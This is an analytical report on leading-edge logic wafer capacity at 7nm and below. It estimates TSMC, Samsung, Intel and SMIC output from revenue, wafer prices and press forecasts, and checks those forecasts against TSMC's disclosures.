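# Leading-edge logic wafer capacity at 7nm and below

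## What a wafer-capacity figure measures

Leading-edge logic chips are the processors that run smartphones, personal computers, servers and AI systems. Manufacturers build them on wafers, discs of silicon 300 millimeters across, and cut each finished wafer into dozens or hundreds of chips called dies. Four companies make nearly all such wafers at the 7-nanometer (7nm) generation and below: Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), Samsung of South Korea, Intel of the United States and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) of China. TSMC is by far the largest. It is a foundry, meaning it makes chips designed by other companies, such as Nvidia and Apple.

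Capacity is usually measured in wafers per month (wpm). Analysts may use this unit for the wafers a plant's machines could process, the wafers it started or the wafers it finished. In a plant that is still growing, those numbers can differ by a factor of three.

### From blank wafer to packaged chip

Production begins with a wafer start, when a fabrication plant, or fab, releases a blank wafer onto the line. Machines then build the circuit layer by layer, starting with the transistors and adding the metal wiring on top. For a typical layer, one machine deposits a film, another coats it with light-sensitive resist, a lithography scanner projects a pattern onto the resist, and an etching machine removes the film that the pattern leaves unprotected. A leading-edge wafer goes through a thousand steps or more and spends roughly three to four months in the fab, sometimes longer on a new process.

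A finished wafer leaves the fab uncut. Technicians test each die electrically, a saw separates the dies, and a packaging plant mounts the good ones on a base that connects them to the rest of a computer. For most AI accelerators, the packaging process is TSMC's CoWoS, which joins logic dies and high-bandwidth memory in one unit. In the *Methodology* for its data on AI chip components, the research group Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for testing and cutting, then about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and final test. It assumes that a logic wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the finished accelerator ships, with a range of eight to fourteen. Adding the time in the fab brings the total from wafer start to accelerator sale to about half a year.

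A large manufacturer runs several generations of process at once. Each generation is called a node, and names such as N7, N5 and N3 are now only labels. Decades ago, the number in a node's name roughly matched a dimension of the transistor, but the most closely spaced metal wires on TSMC's N7 repeat about every 40 nanometers. TSMC's planned A14 node, which follows N2, is named for 14 angstroms, or 1.4 nanometers. If the names were lengths, a step from 2 to 1.4 nanometers would halve the area of a circuit and so double the density. Chief executive C.C. Wei put the gain in chip density at close to 20% in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

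Node labels aren't consistent across companies either. In 2021 Intel renamed a version of its 10nm process "Intel 7". Nodes also come in families. TSMC's N6 belongs to the N7 family, and the processes it markets as "4nm" belong to the N5 family. Anyone adding a "4nm" capacity figure to a "5nm" one should first check whether the "5nm" figure already includes the "4nm" capacity.

### Capacity, starts, output and working dies

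Installed capacity is the number of wafers a fab's machines could process in a month if customers ordered enough to fill the lines. Utilization is the share of that capacity the fab uses. Wafer starts are the blank wafers the fab releases into production, and output is the number of finished wafers that leave the fab. Customers can use only the dies that work, and yield is the share of dies that do.

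Suppose a fab can process 10,000 wafers a month, customers order 8,000, each wafer has room for 60 large dies, and 70% of the dies work. Utilization is 80%, and the fab produces 336,000 working dies a month. Multiplying capacity by dies per wafer would give 600,000.

TSMC publishes company-wide capacity and shipments in its 2025 annual report. It shipped 12.9 million wafers in 2024 against a capacity of 16–17 million, and 15.0 million in 2025 against 17–18 million. Shipments were thus 76–81% of capacity in 2024 and 83–88% in 2025, but these percentages are only a rough guide to utilization because many wafers shipped in January went through most of their processing the year before. The totals are also a poor guide to the leading edge because they cover every node, with smaller wafers converted by area into "12-inch equivalents". TSMC gives the same capacity range, 17–18 million, for 2026,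 even though it plans to put 70–80% of that year's $60–64 billion capital budget into advanced processes.

Timing causes larger errors than utilization does. Suppose a hypothetical fab starts 2,000 wafers in January and raises its monthly starts by 2,000 each month, reaching 24,000 in December. Each wafer takes three months to finish, and the fab scraps none.

| Quarter | Wafers started | Wafers finished |
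|---|---|---|
| First | 12,000 | 0 |
| Second | 30,000 | 12,000 |
| Third | 48,000 | 30,000 |
| Fourth | 66,000 | 48,000 |
| Year | 156,000 | 90,000 |

A December headline could accurately report this fab's capacity as 24,000 wafers per month. Multiplied by twelve, that is 288,000 wafers a year, more than three times what the fab finished that year. If starts then hold at 24,000 a month, the fab will finish 282,000 wafers the following year. A year-end rate therefore mostly describes the next year's supply. Epoch AI handles this problem for packaging by treating year-end figures as snapshots, interpolating linearly between them to get a capacity for each month, and adding up the months.

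The same lag appears in TSMC's accounts. According to the *Q4 FY2022 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), a third-party record, N3 entered volume production late in 2022. Two quarters later, in the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), finance chief Wendell Huang attributed 30% of wafer revenue to 5nm and 23% to 7nm. Together they account for all of the 53% that came from advanced nodes, so N3's share rounded to zero. Inventory rose by three days of sales to 99, mainly because TSMC had made N3 wafers that it had not yet shipped.

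N2 followed a similar course after entering high-volume manufacturing in the fourth quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it brought in 3% of wafer revenue, and its ramp raised inventory by seven days to 87. A quarter later, N2's share had reached 8% and inventory had fallen to 82 days as shipments grew, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese account and transcript of the earnings call.

### How TSMC's N7 lines emptied

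Utilization matters most when demand falls, because the fab processes fewer wafers with the same machines. TSMC's N7 family is the clearest recent case at the leading edge. In the *Q3 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2022), Wei warned that N7 and N6 utilization would fall below the level of the previous three years, starting in the fourth quarter. Smartphone and PC sales had weakened, and some customers had delayed products. When an analyst asked why other nodes stayed busy, Wei replied that most of TSMC's smartphone and PC customers happened to be on N7 and N6, and that early in the year they had still been forecasting very high demand. He called the problem cyclical and expected a pickup in the second half of 2023.

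By January 2023 utilization was lower than TSMC had expected three months earlier, and Wei predicted a milder pickup. In April, in the *Q1 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), he said that N7 would recover "but slowly", and that Wi-Fi, radio and other connectivity chips would help fill the production lines over time. TSMC gave no utilization percentage with any of these statements. Its gross margin is an indirect indicator, because a fab depreciates whether or not it is processing wafers. The margin fell from 62.2% in the last quarter of 2022 to 54.1% two quarters later. Huang named lower utilization as a main cause each time, though exchange rates and electricity prices also contributed.

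Multiplying TSMC's total revenue by the 7nm share of wafer revenue gives a rough sense of the fall in N7. The 2025 and 2026 rows use the same kind of disclosure, from TSMC's third-quarter 2025 results, its second-quarter release (2026) and the transcript published by 张.

| Quarter | Total revenue ($bn) | 7nm share of wafer revenue | Implied 7nm revenue ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 20.2 | 26% | 5.3 |
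| Q4 2022 | 19.9 | 22% | 4.4 |
| Q1 2023 | 16.7 | 20% | 3.3 |
| Q2 2023 | 15.7 | 23% | 3.6 |
| Q3 2025 | 33.1 | 14% | 4.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 40.2 | 11% | 4.4 |
| Q3 2026 | 46.7 | 10% | 4.7 |

The last column is somewhat too high throughout, because total revenue includes packaging and other services. Epoch AI's wafer-revenue figures for the third quarter of 2025 imply that wafers made up about 87% of the total. Still, implied 7nm revenue fell by more than a third in two quarters. If prices held steady, the number of N7 wafers that TSMC shipped fell by the same proportion.

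TSMC also cut back its planned N7 expansion. It had intended to build two fabs in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, one for 28nm chips and one for N7. In October 2022 Wei said that the N7 plan "has been adjusted" while the 28nm fab stayed on schedule. Six months later TSMC also redirected the 28nm project toward more advanced nodes, which SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, attributed to fear of oversupply in older nodes. Kaohsiung is now one of the two sites where TSMC is ramping N2. A forecast that included the announced N7 fab would have counted wafers that TSMC never made.

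Based on the table, TSMC's implied 7nm revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 40% above its low of early 2023. The 7nm share of wafer revenue was nevertheless down to 10%, because the rest of the company grew much faster. Price changes may account for part of the recovery, and TSMC has not said how full the lines are.

Production lines are also less clearly tied to a single node than they were. In July 2026 TSMC described "flexible capacity support among N7, N5, and N3 nodes", as well as the conversion of 5nm tools to 3nm work. Wei gave no volumes and did not explain the mechanics. Several nodes use many of the same types of machine, so TSMC may mean that N7 lines carry out some of the steps for N5 or N3 wafers. If so, each node no longer has a fixed capacity, and separate estimates for N7, N5 and N3 could count the same machines twice.

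### Where the numbers come from

Company accounts and earnings calls are the best evidence, especially about the past. TSMC reports each node's share of wafer revenue every quarter, based on shipments, and analysts can estimate the number of wafers by dividing that revenue by an estimated price. TSMC does not publish capacity by node, and its forecasts are less reliable than its accounts. In October 2022 it expected to grow in 2023. In January 2023 it expected slight growth, in April a decline in the low to middle single digits, and in July a decline of around 10%. Forecasting is difficult partly because TSMC plans from its customers' forecasts, which Wei has learned to discount. "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth," he told analysts in July 2026.

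Some figures in call transcripts come from analysts rather than the company. On the January 2023 call, Randy Abrams of Credit Suisse estimated the capacity of TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan at about 200,000 wafers while asking about costs, and Huang neither confirmed nor corrected the figure. Unofficial transcripts also contain errors. The same record places future N2 production in "Chengdu", evidently a mishearing of Hsinchu. The Chinese account of the third-quarter 2026 call gives nearly 25 construction projects in its summary but nearly 20 fabs in its transcript.

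Analyst models come next, and their value depends on whether outsiders can see the assumptions. Epoch AI publishes its price ranges and timing rules. Its estimates of TSMC's 3nm output in 2025 were 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. That is close for figures that TSMC does not disclose, but the agreement is weaker evidence if both models start from the same TSMC revenue.

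Press reports from Taiwan are the most detailed source but also the least certain. Newspapers such as the *Economic Daily News* and the *Commercial Times* often print monthly capacity for a single node or fab, usually citing unnamed people in the supply chain and often without saying whether the number means starts, output or installed capability. Many readers outside Taiwan see these reports through TrendForce News, which summarizes other outlets' stories in English. The site belongs to the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, whose analysts separately publish research and forecasts. "According to TrendForce" can therefore mean a forecast by the firm or one newspaper's anonymous source, and readers have to check the article to tell which. Several articles that repeat the same newspaper report count as one source. Such reports are also used in models. Epoch AI, for example, takes its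 year-end packaging figures from trade publications and TrendForce.

Even careful sources define the leading edge differently. TSMC's "advanced technologies" are 7nm and below, which made up 77% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or 66% without the 7nm family. Epoch AI's logic data cover only the 3nm and 5nm families, because the AI accelerators it tracks use those. Excluding 7nm removes a larger share of wafers than of revenue, since a 7nm wafer sells for less than a 3nm one. Differing definitions also complicate market-share estimates. Analysts often credit TSMC with about 90% of the world's advanced capacity, but Epoch AI could not tell whether that number included 7nm, so it used a range of 85–95% for 5nm and below.

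## Estimating how many wafers each company makes now

Dividing revenue by price works for TSMC because it reports wafer revenue by node. Samsung, Intel and SMIC don't, so estimates for them start from individual fabs, large orders or the chips that reach the market, and are much rougher.

### TSMC's revenue divided by its prices

The calculation for any node is:

wafers shipped = total revenue × share from wafers × node's share of wafer revenue ÷ average price per wafer

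TSMC's accounts provide every figure needed for the estimate except the price per wafer. In 2025 TSMC earned NT$3.27 trillion of its NT$3.81 trillion in revenue from wafers, or 85.9%. That share has been falling, from 86.9% in 2024 to 84.5% in the second-quarter accounts of TSMC (2026).

The wafer price has to come from a source outside the company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* gives median prices of $20,000 for a 3nm wafer (range $17,000–22,000) and $17,500 for a 5nm wafer (range $16,000–19,000). The table compares the resulting wafer counts for 2025 with SemiAnalysis's separate estimate for 3nm.

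| Quarter of 2025 | 3nm wafers, Epoch AI | 3nm wafers, SemiAnalysis | 5nm wafers, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 442,000 |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 533,000 |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 617,000 |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 576,000 |

In the fourth quarter TSMC was therefore shipping about 133,000 wafers a month at 3nm and 192,000 at 5nm. Its 3nm output had grown more than fivefold since the first quarter of 2024, when Epoch AI counted 72,000 wafers for the quarter, or 24,000 a month.

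Dividing TSMC's 3nm revenue by SemiAnalysis's wafer counts gives an average price of $20,800 to $22,700 per wafer, depending on the quarter. Epoch AI suggests its use of a fixed price may explain the difference, since the real average changes with the mix of customers and 3nm variants.

### What a wafer costs

Press reports agree on a price of about $30,000 for a 2nm wafer but not on the price of a 3nm wafer. In September 2025 TrendForce put 3nm at around $20,000, and later that year it relayed a supply-chain figure of $25,000–27,000. SemiAnalysis's counts for 2025 fit the lower price better. The higher price could still be right for newer 3nm variants or for smaller customers.

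The 2025 column below uses Epoch AI's medians for N5, N4 and N3. The N7 row is the least certain because its 2025 figure is rounded up from a 2020 estimate of about $9,300 by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University. The other columns apply the 5–10% annual increases that the press reported for both 2026 and 2027.

| Node | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | about $10,000 | – | $10,500–11,000 |
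| N5 | $17,500 | $18,400–19,300 | $19,300–21,200 |
| N4 | $18,500 | $19,400–20,400 | $20,400–22,400 |
| N3 | $20,000 | $21,000–22,000 | $22,100–24,200 |
| N2 | – | about $30,000 | $31,500–33,000 |

TSMC has not confirmed any of these rises. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company does not comment on pricing, according to The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027*. The reports for 2027 also disagree:

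- In July 2026 TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026) relayed base rises of 5–10% from Nikkei. High-performance computing customers would pay another 10–15% on orders above the volume they had committed to.
- In September 杨 (2026), in *报道：台积电明年1月起上调晶圆代工价格3%至6%，订单能见度延伸至2030年*, cited a DigiTimes report of 3–6%, with the largest rises at 2nm and 3nm.
- In October 金融界's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026) passed on a Korean report of 6–8% for the most advanced wafers, on top of an earlier rise of 10–20%.
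- In November the figure in TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) was up to 20%.

According to the DigiTimes report, the new prices apply when wafers leave the fab. If so, wafers that TSMC started in autumn 2026 and finishes in January will sell at the 2027 price, and revenue will jump at once. An analyst who still used the old price to estimate wafer output would mistake the jump for extra wafers.

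The prices are roughly consistent with TSMC's total shipments. They imply about 4.9 million wafers at 7nm and below in 2025, a third of the 15.0 million that TSMC shipped. The other 10.1 million wafers would then average about $2,700 each, close to the roughly $2,900 that Khan and Mann estimated for 28nm. This check would reveal a gross error, but it isn't precise enough to show whether a 3nm wafer costs $20,000 or $26,000.

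### The third quarter of 2026

TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If wafers made up 84.5% of that, as they did in the second quarter, they brought in about $39.5 billion. *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026) attributes 8% of wafer revenue to N2, 33% to N3, 28% to N5 and 10% to N7.

| Node family | Revenue ($bn) | Assumed price | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
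| N2 | 3.2 | $30,000 | 35,000 |
| N3 | 13.0 | $20,000 | 217,000 |
| N3, higher price | 13.0 | $26,000 | 167,000 |
| N5 | 11.0 | $17,500 | 210,000 |
| N7 | 3.9 | $10,000 | 132,000 |

The N3 count at $20,000 a wafer is higher than the figures in supply-chain reports. TechNode put 3nm capacity at 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter. The investment firm Wedbush, cited in TrendForce's *TSMC’s 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026), estimated 150,000 starts a month in the first half of the year and expected 180,000 early in the fourth quarter. Wedbush's lower figure is the fairer comparison because a wafer takes three to four months to make, so most of those shipped in the third quarter were started in the first half.

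A higher price would close most of the gap. At $25,000–27,000 a wafer, N3 output comes to 161,000–174,000 a month. Matching Wedbush's 150,000 would take an average price of about $28,900.

The gap was much smaller in the second quarter. N3 revenue was about $10.1 billion, which implies 169,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each, within TechNode's range. Revenue then rose 28% the next quarter. No report shows N3 capacity growing that fast, so part of the increase probably came from something other than new capacity.

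Price rises are the simplest explanation. TechNode also reported that TSMC planned to raise 3nm prices by up to 15% in the second half of 2026. A 10% rise for 2026 and then another 15% would raise Epoch AI's price of $20,000 to $25,300 and bring the wafer count to about 172,000 a month. But that calculation uses the top of both ranges, and Nikkei reported that TSMC was delaying its increases until 2027.

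The mix of wafers may also have shifted toward more expensive variants, and the capacity reports could be too low. In March 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) predicted that N3 lines would run above 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of the year, partly because TSMC was moving some process steps to other fabs. A count of the machines in the main N3 fab would miss that extra output.

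If N3 wafers sold for an average of $23,000 to $27,000, TSMC shipped roughly 160,000 to 190,000 of them a month. That is a better working estimate for late 2026 than the 217,000 calculated from the 2025 price. If N5 prices rose, the N5 count also falls, to 191,000–200,000 a month. The published N2 share of 8% could be anything from 7.5% to 8.5% before rounding, which alone puts the N2 count anywhere from 33,000 to 37,000 a month.

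### From N5 to N3

The N5 family has been the main source of AI accelerators since Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. The H100 uses a version that Nvidia calls 4N, and its successor, Blackwell, uses 4NP. TSMC reports both as 5nm and doesn't publish a separate figure for "4nm" wafers.

Accelerator designers were slower to adopt N3. Its first version, N3B, had yield problems and cost too much for the density it offered, according to Chiam and colleagues. TSMC then introduced N3E, which relaxed the design and needed far fewer EUV layers, and later N3P. Phone and PC processors still took most of the early output.

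Several companies are now moving their AI accelerators to N3 at the same time. Google's TPU v7 uses N3E, while Amazon's Trainium3 and Nvidia's Rubin use N3P. AMD adopted N3 with the MI350X and is using N2 for the MI400's main compute dies. But Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell chips than Rubin chips in 2026, so N5 wafers still matter a great deal to AI supply.

In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC earned 37% of its wafer revenue from N5 and 23% from N3 (TSMC, 2025). A year later, N3's share was five percentage points larger than N5's. N3 revenue had almost doubled, while N5 revenue had risen only from $10.8 billion to $11.0 billion. If N5 prices rose by 5–10% over that year, TSMC shipped 3–7% fewer N5 wafers.

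Part of that decline may be deliberate. In October 2026 Wei said that TSMC was still converting 5nm tools in Taiwan to 3nm work, according to the transcript 张 published. Converting tools is faster than building a fab, but it reduces N5 capacity. An estimate that adds the converted capacity to N3 therefore has to subtract it from N5, and the two wafer counts may differ because a 3nm wafer generally needs more processing.

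### Samsung's lines and the Tesla order

TSMC's share of world capacity offers one way to estimate how many wafers the other manufacturers make. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 85–95% of capacity at 5nm and below. Based on TSMC's output in the fourth quarter of 2025, the other manufacturers together would make 17,000 to 57,000 wafers a month, with a middle value of 36,000. This estimate is only rough because the assumed share is an analysts' rule of thumb. It also excludes 7nm-class lines, which matter most for Intel and SMIC.

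Samsung is the only one of the three with a long record of making leading-edge chips for outside customers. In 2022 it became the first company to produce chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on every side for better control of the current. Samsung introduced them at 3nm, and TSMC at N2. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Samsung's 2nm Exynos 2600 phone processor reached the market in the first quarter of 2026, before any product with a TSMC 2nm chip.

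Samsung was early, but its volume is not comparable to TSMC's, largely because its yields are low. Samsung does not publish its yields. According to the Korean report relayed by 金融界, its target for SF2P, the second version of its 2nm process, is more than 70%. That target suggests that actual yields are lower. A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month at a 50% yield supplies as many working dies as one that processes 12,500 at 80%. Comparing wafer capacity alone therefore overstates Samsung's output of working dies relative to TSMC's.

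Samsung has tried to make up for this by charging less. In September 2025 it cut its 2nm wafer price to about $20,000, a third below TSMC's, according to a DigiTimes story summarized by I-Connect007. If both companies' wafers hold the same number of dies, Samsung's customers pay the same per working die as TSMC's when Samsung's yield is two-thirds of TSMC's, for example 50% against 75%.

Samsung's largest known 2nm order is from Tesla. In July 2025 Samsung disclosed a $16.5 billion contract running to the end of 2033, and Elon Musk said Samsung would use its new fab in Taylor, Texas, to make Tesla's AI6 chip. At $20,000 a wafer, the contract would pay for 825,000 wafers, or about 8,000 a month over its full term. Output would be well below that average in the early years, though Musk called the $16.5 billion a minimum.

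The order is better evidence of future demand than of current production. Chiam and colleagues report that Tesla is splitting both its AI5 and AI6 chips between Samsung and TSMC. The analyst Ben Bajarin wrote in *The GPU Tsunami* (July 2026) that Samsung's business with Tesla and Groq was not yet proof of volume.

### Intel's fabs

Intel mostly makes chips for itself, so its foundry revenue consists largely of internal charges and can't be divided by a market price per wafer to estimate its output. Sales of Intel processors don't help much either, because TSMC makes parts of several of them, including the Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC chips on N3.

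A count of Intel's leading-edge wafers has to start with Intel 7, which is close to TSMC's N7 in density. Intel 7 still accounts for a large part of Intel's output, but including it would overstate Intel's capacity to make new AI chips. The next processes, Intel 4 and Intel 3, are Intel's first to use EUV.

Intel's newest process in production, 18A, combines gate-all-around transistors with power wiring on the back of the wafer. Intel makes 18A wafers in volume at Fab 52 in Arizona, and the first major product, Panther Lake, went on sale in early 2026. Press reports put the fab's maximum output near 40,000 wafers a month when fully equipped, so that figure is an upper limit on current output. It is also higher than 36,000, the middle value for all of TSMC's rivals combined under Epoch AI's assumption.

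In July 2025, Intel warned investors that it might pause or cancel its next process, 14A, if it failed to win a significant outside customer. Outside orders were still small a year later, and Bajarin expected the first large ones to be for packaging, since a customer can try Intel's packaging without moving its most important die to an unproven process. Anyone who includes 14A wafers in a forecast is assuming that Intel will win outside customers as well as install the machines.

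### SMIC and Huawei's Ascend chips

SMIC makes 7nm and 5nm-class chips without EUV machines, which export controls keep it from buying. It uses an older type of scanner that can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometers apart. N7-class wiring needs lines about 40 nanometers apart, so SMIC has to create more lines than the scanner can print.

The usual method is to print a set of lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the originals. Each line leaves two thin walls of film behind, which halves the spacing. Repeating the process halves it again. TSMC made its first N7 chips without EUV, so the method works. But each round adds deposition and etching steps, takes up machine time and creates more chances for defects. These problems grow at 5nm, where more layers need this process and the patterns have to line up more precisely.

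Defects lower yield most on large dies. In the simplest model, yield equals e^(−AD), where A is die area and D is the number of defects per unit area. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that yield on Huawei's latest Ascend AI chips had reached nearly 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. For a die of 6 square centimeters, a 40% yield implies about 0.15 defects per square centimeter. A phone chip of 1 square centimeter would have a yield of 86% on the same line. SMIC can therefore run a workable phone-chip business even though most large AI dies made on the same process are defective.

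SMIC reports its revenue by wafer size rather than by node, so outsiders can't repeat the TSMC calculation. Estimates published in 2025 generally put its capacity at 7nm and below in the tens of thousands of wafers a month. Huawei's phone processors use some of that capacity, which leaves less for its Ascend chips.

Ascend sales are a poor guide to SMIC's output because many of the dies came from TSMC. Huawei obtained them through intermediaries before TSMC stopped the shipments in late 2024. In 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that Huawei had more than two million of these dies, while SemiAnalysis estimated nearly three million. The Ascend 910C uses two dies, so the stock was enough for roughly 1 million to 1.5 million accelerators, before packaging losses. Most of the Ascend chips that Huawei shipped in 2025 probably used these dies. Huawei cannot replenish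 the stock, so SMIC's share of Ascend supply should rise as it runs down.

Estimates of how many Ascend chips China could make without that stock depend heavily on yield. A wafer has room for about 90 dies of 6 square centimeters, so a 40% yield gives 36 working dies. At that rate, 10,000 wafers a month would produce 4.3 million dies a year, more than the TSMC stock. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if all of them were 910Cs, which have two dies each, and SMIC made every die, Huawei would need fewer than 1,000 wafers a month at a 40% yield. Either SMIC's yield was far below 40%, or something other than wafers, such as the supply of high-bandwidth memory, limited Huawei's output, or Kessler's figure was too low.

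## Forecasting capacity growth and testing the forecasts

TSMC is adding most of its new leading-edge capacity at N2 and N3, and Taiwanese newspapers print new forecasts for both nodes every few weeks. TSMC doesn't confirm these forecasts, but analysts can check them against the growth rates and fab opening dates it publishes.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

All the figures below are in wafers per month. The newspapers switch between capacity, starts and output, so small differences between rows mean little.

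| Published | Original source | N2, end of 2026 | N3, end of 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | JPMorgan | – | 140,000–145,000 | – |
| 2 January 2026 | Liberty Times | 140,000 | about 160,000 | – |
| 2 January | Commercial Times | 100,000 | – | – |
| 27 April | Economic Daily News | nearly 100,000 | 180,000 | – |
| 3 August | Economic Daily News | nearly 100,000 | 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter | – |
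| 14 September | United Daily News | 90,000 | 180,000 | N2 110,000 and N3 210,000 by mid-year |
| 28 September | Economic Daily News | 120,000 | nearly 180,000 | N3 200,000–210,000 |

The January rows come from TrendForce's *Earnings Call Preview* (2026), the April row from its *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026) and the August row from its *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). In September, *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) relayed reporting from the United Daily News, and *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片* (董) relayed reporting from the Economic Daily News.

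Other articles add no independent evidence. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) took the August forecast from a Chinese website, which had taken it from the Economic Daily News. In October, 东方财富网's *台积电有望提前完成明年产能目标 美银料2纳米制程营收贡献升至11%* (2026) repeated the 120,000 figure. The article also attributed to TSMC an older forecast of 110,000–140,000 N2 wafers for the end of 2027, a range that 董 had described as the market's expectation.

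The N3 forecasts rose until April and then settled at 180,000 wafers a month, up from 120,000–130,000 at the end of 2025. TSMC normally stops adding capacity once a node reaches its target, but it made an exception for N3 because of AI demand. The forecast fits the revenue-based estimate of 160,000–190,000 for the third quarter of 2026.

The N2 forecasts have not converged. In September, two newspapers from the same publishing group printed figures 30,000 apart within two weeks. TSMC can't install that much equipment in that time, so the difference must come from the newspapers' sources or from what they were counting. 董 links the higher figure to customers raising their N2 reservations by 10–20%, but extra orders in September would not add capacity by December.

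TSMC's revenue is a reason to be cautious about the higher figures. The August report put N2 starts at 50,000–60,000 a month in the first half of 2026, and many of those wafers should have shipped in the third quarter. At $30,000 a wafer, TSMC's N2 revenue corresponds to only about 35,000 a month. Shipments of 55,000 a month would fit that revenue only if the average price were about $19,000. It's more likely that TSMC reached the reported rate late in the half, that the first wafers took longer than usual, or that the newspaper was describing installed capacity.

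Bank of America made a similar overestimate. It expected N2 to bring in 11% of third-quarter revenue, which would have meant about 48,000 wafers a month, but TSMC reported 8%. A year-end capacity of about 100,000 wafers a month is therefore a safer working figure than 120,000, and actual output will be lower still.

### Why A16 belongs with N2

Most forecasts for "2nm" cover a family of processes. In October 2025 Wei said that N2P (an improved N2) and A16 would both enter volume production in the second half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Confirms N2P for 2H26* (2025). He expected N2, N2P and A16 together to form one large, long-lived node. His prepared remarks a year later, in the transcript 张 published, did not mention whether A16 production had begun.

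A16 uses the same generation of transistor as N2 but moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. TSMC can therefore make both with many of the same machines, so adding a separate A16 forecast to an N2-family forecast would probably count capacity twice. However, building wiring on the back requires extra steps, so a line that changes from N2 to A16 may finish fewer wafers unless TSMC adds equipment.

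### Checking N2 against TSMC's growth figures

At TSMC's North America Technology Symposium in 2026, senior vice president Cliff Hou said that N2 output in its first year would be 45% higher than N3 output in 2023. N3 brought in 6% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2023, when total revenue was $69.3 billion. If wafers made up 86.9% of total revenue, as in 2024, and N3 wafers sold for $20,000 each, TSMC shipped about 181,000 N3 wafers that year. A 45% increase would put N2's first-year output at about 262,000 wafers.

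By the end of September 2026, TSMC had shipped about 139,000 N2 wafers, based on its revenue in the second and third quarters. To reach Hou's figure, it would need to ship another 123,000 in the fourth. If revenue that quarter matches the $53.3 billion midpoint of TSMC's forecast, N2 would only have to keep its 8% share of revenue. Hou's figure is therefore easy to reach, and it is consistent with every forecast in the table.

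Hou also said that N2 capacity would grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, or 2.9-fold over two years. At that rate, 100,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 would become 289,000 at the end of 2028. If Hou meant average capacity in each year, and the 2026 average is about 68,000, the 2028 average would be 195,000.

In October 2026 Wei gave a more useful figure when he said N2-family annual capacity would more than double in 2027. *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%！AI需求、2奈米擴產與毛利率展望 8要點一次看* (黃, 2026) reported this as a doubling. The next table shows what even an exact doubling requires, assuming N2 capacity began 2026 at 35,000 wafers a month and grows by equal steps within each year.

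| N2 capacity at end of 2026 | Average in 2026 | Average needed in 2027 | Capacity needed at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 62,500 | 125,000 | 160,000 |
| 100,000 | 67,500 | 135,000 | 170,000 |
| 120,000 | 77,500 | 155,000 | 190,000 |
| 140,000 | 87,500 | 175,000 | 210,000 |

Every row ends above the market's earlier range of 110,000–140,000 for the end of 2027. The United Daily News forecast of 110,000 for mid-2027 looks especially low. If capacity rises from 100,000 in December 2026 to 110,000 in June 2027, it averages 105,000 in the first half. An average of 135,000 for the year would then require an average of 165,000 in the second half.

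However, Wei may have meant finished wafers. Suppose N2 starts rose from zero in September 2025 to 35,000 a month by December, then to 100,000 by December 2026 and 110,000 by mid-2027. If each wafer takes four months, the fabs would finish about 520,000 wafers in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2027. Output would more than double, so the mid-2027 forecast need not change.

Some evidence supports the stricter reading. 董 gives N3 capacity growth of about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. Working back from 210,000 wafers a month in 2027 puts N3 capacity at nearly 70,000 in 2022, when TSMC shipped almost no N3 wafers. That growth rate only makes sense for installed capacity, and TSMC may define N2 capacity the same way. If so, N2 capacity should reach at least 160,000–170,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027.

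### Cleanroom space

Fabs need cleanrooms, large halls with filtered air, before they can install machines. Chiam and colleagues identified cleanroom space as the reason TSMC couldn't simply start more N3 wafers. In March 2026 they expected N3 supply to fall short of demand for the next two years. TSMC's schedule for new N3 fabs, as of October 2026, supports them:

| New N3 fab | Planned start of volume production |
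|---|---|
| Tainan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 2028 |

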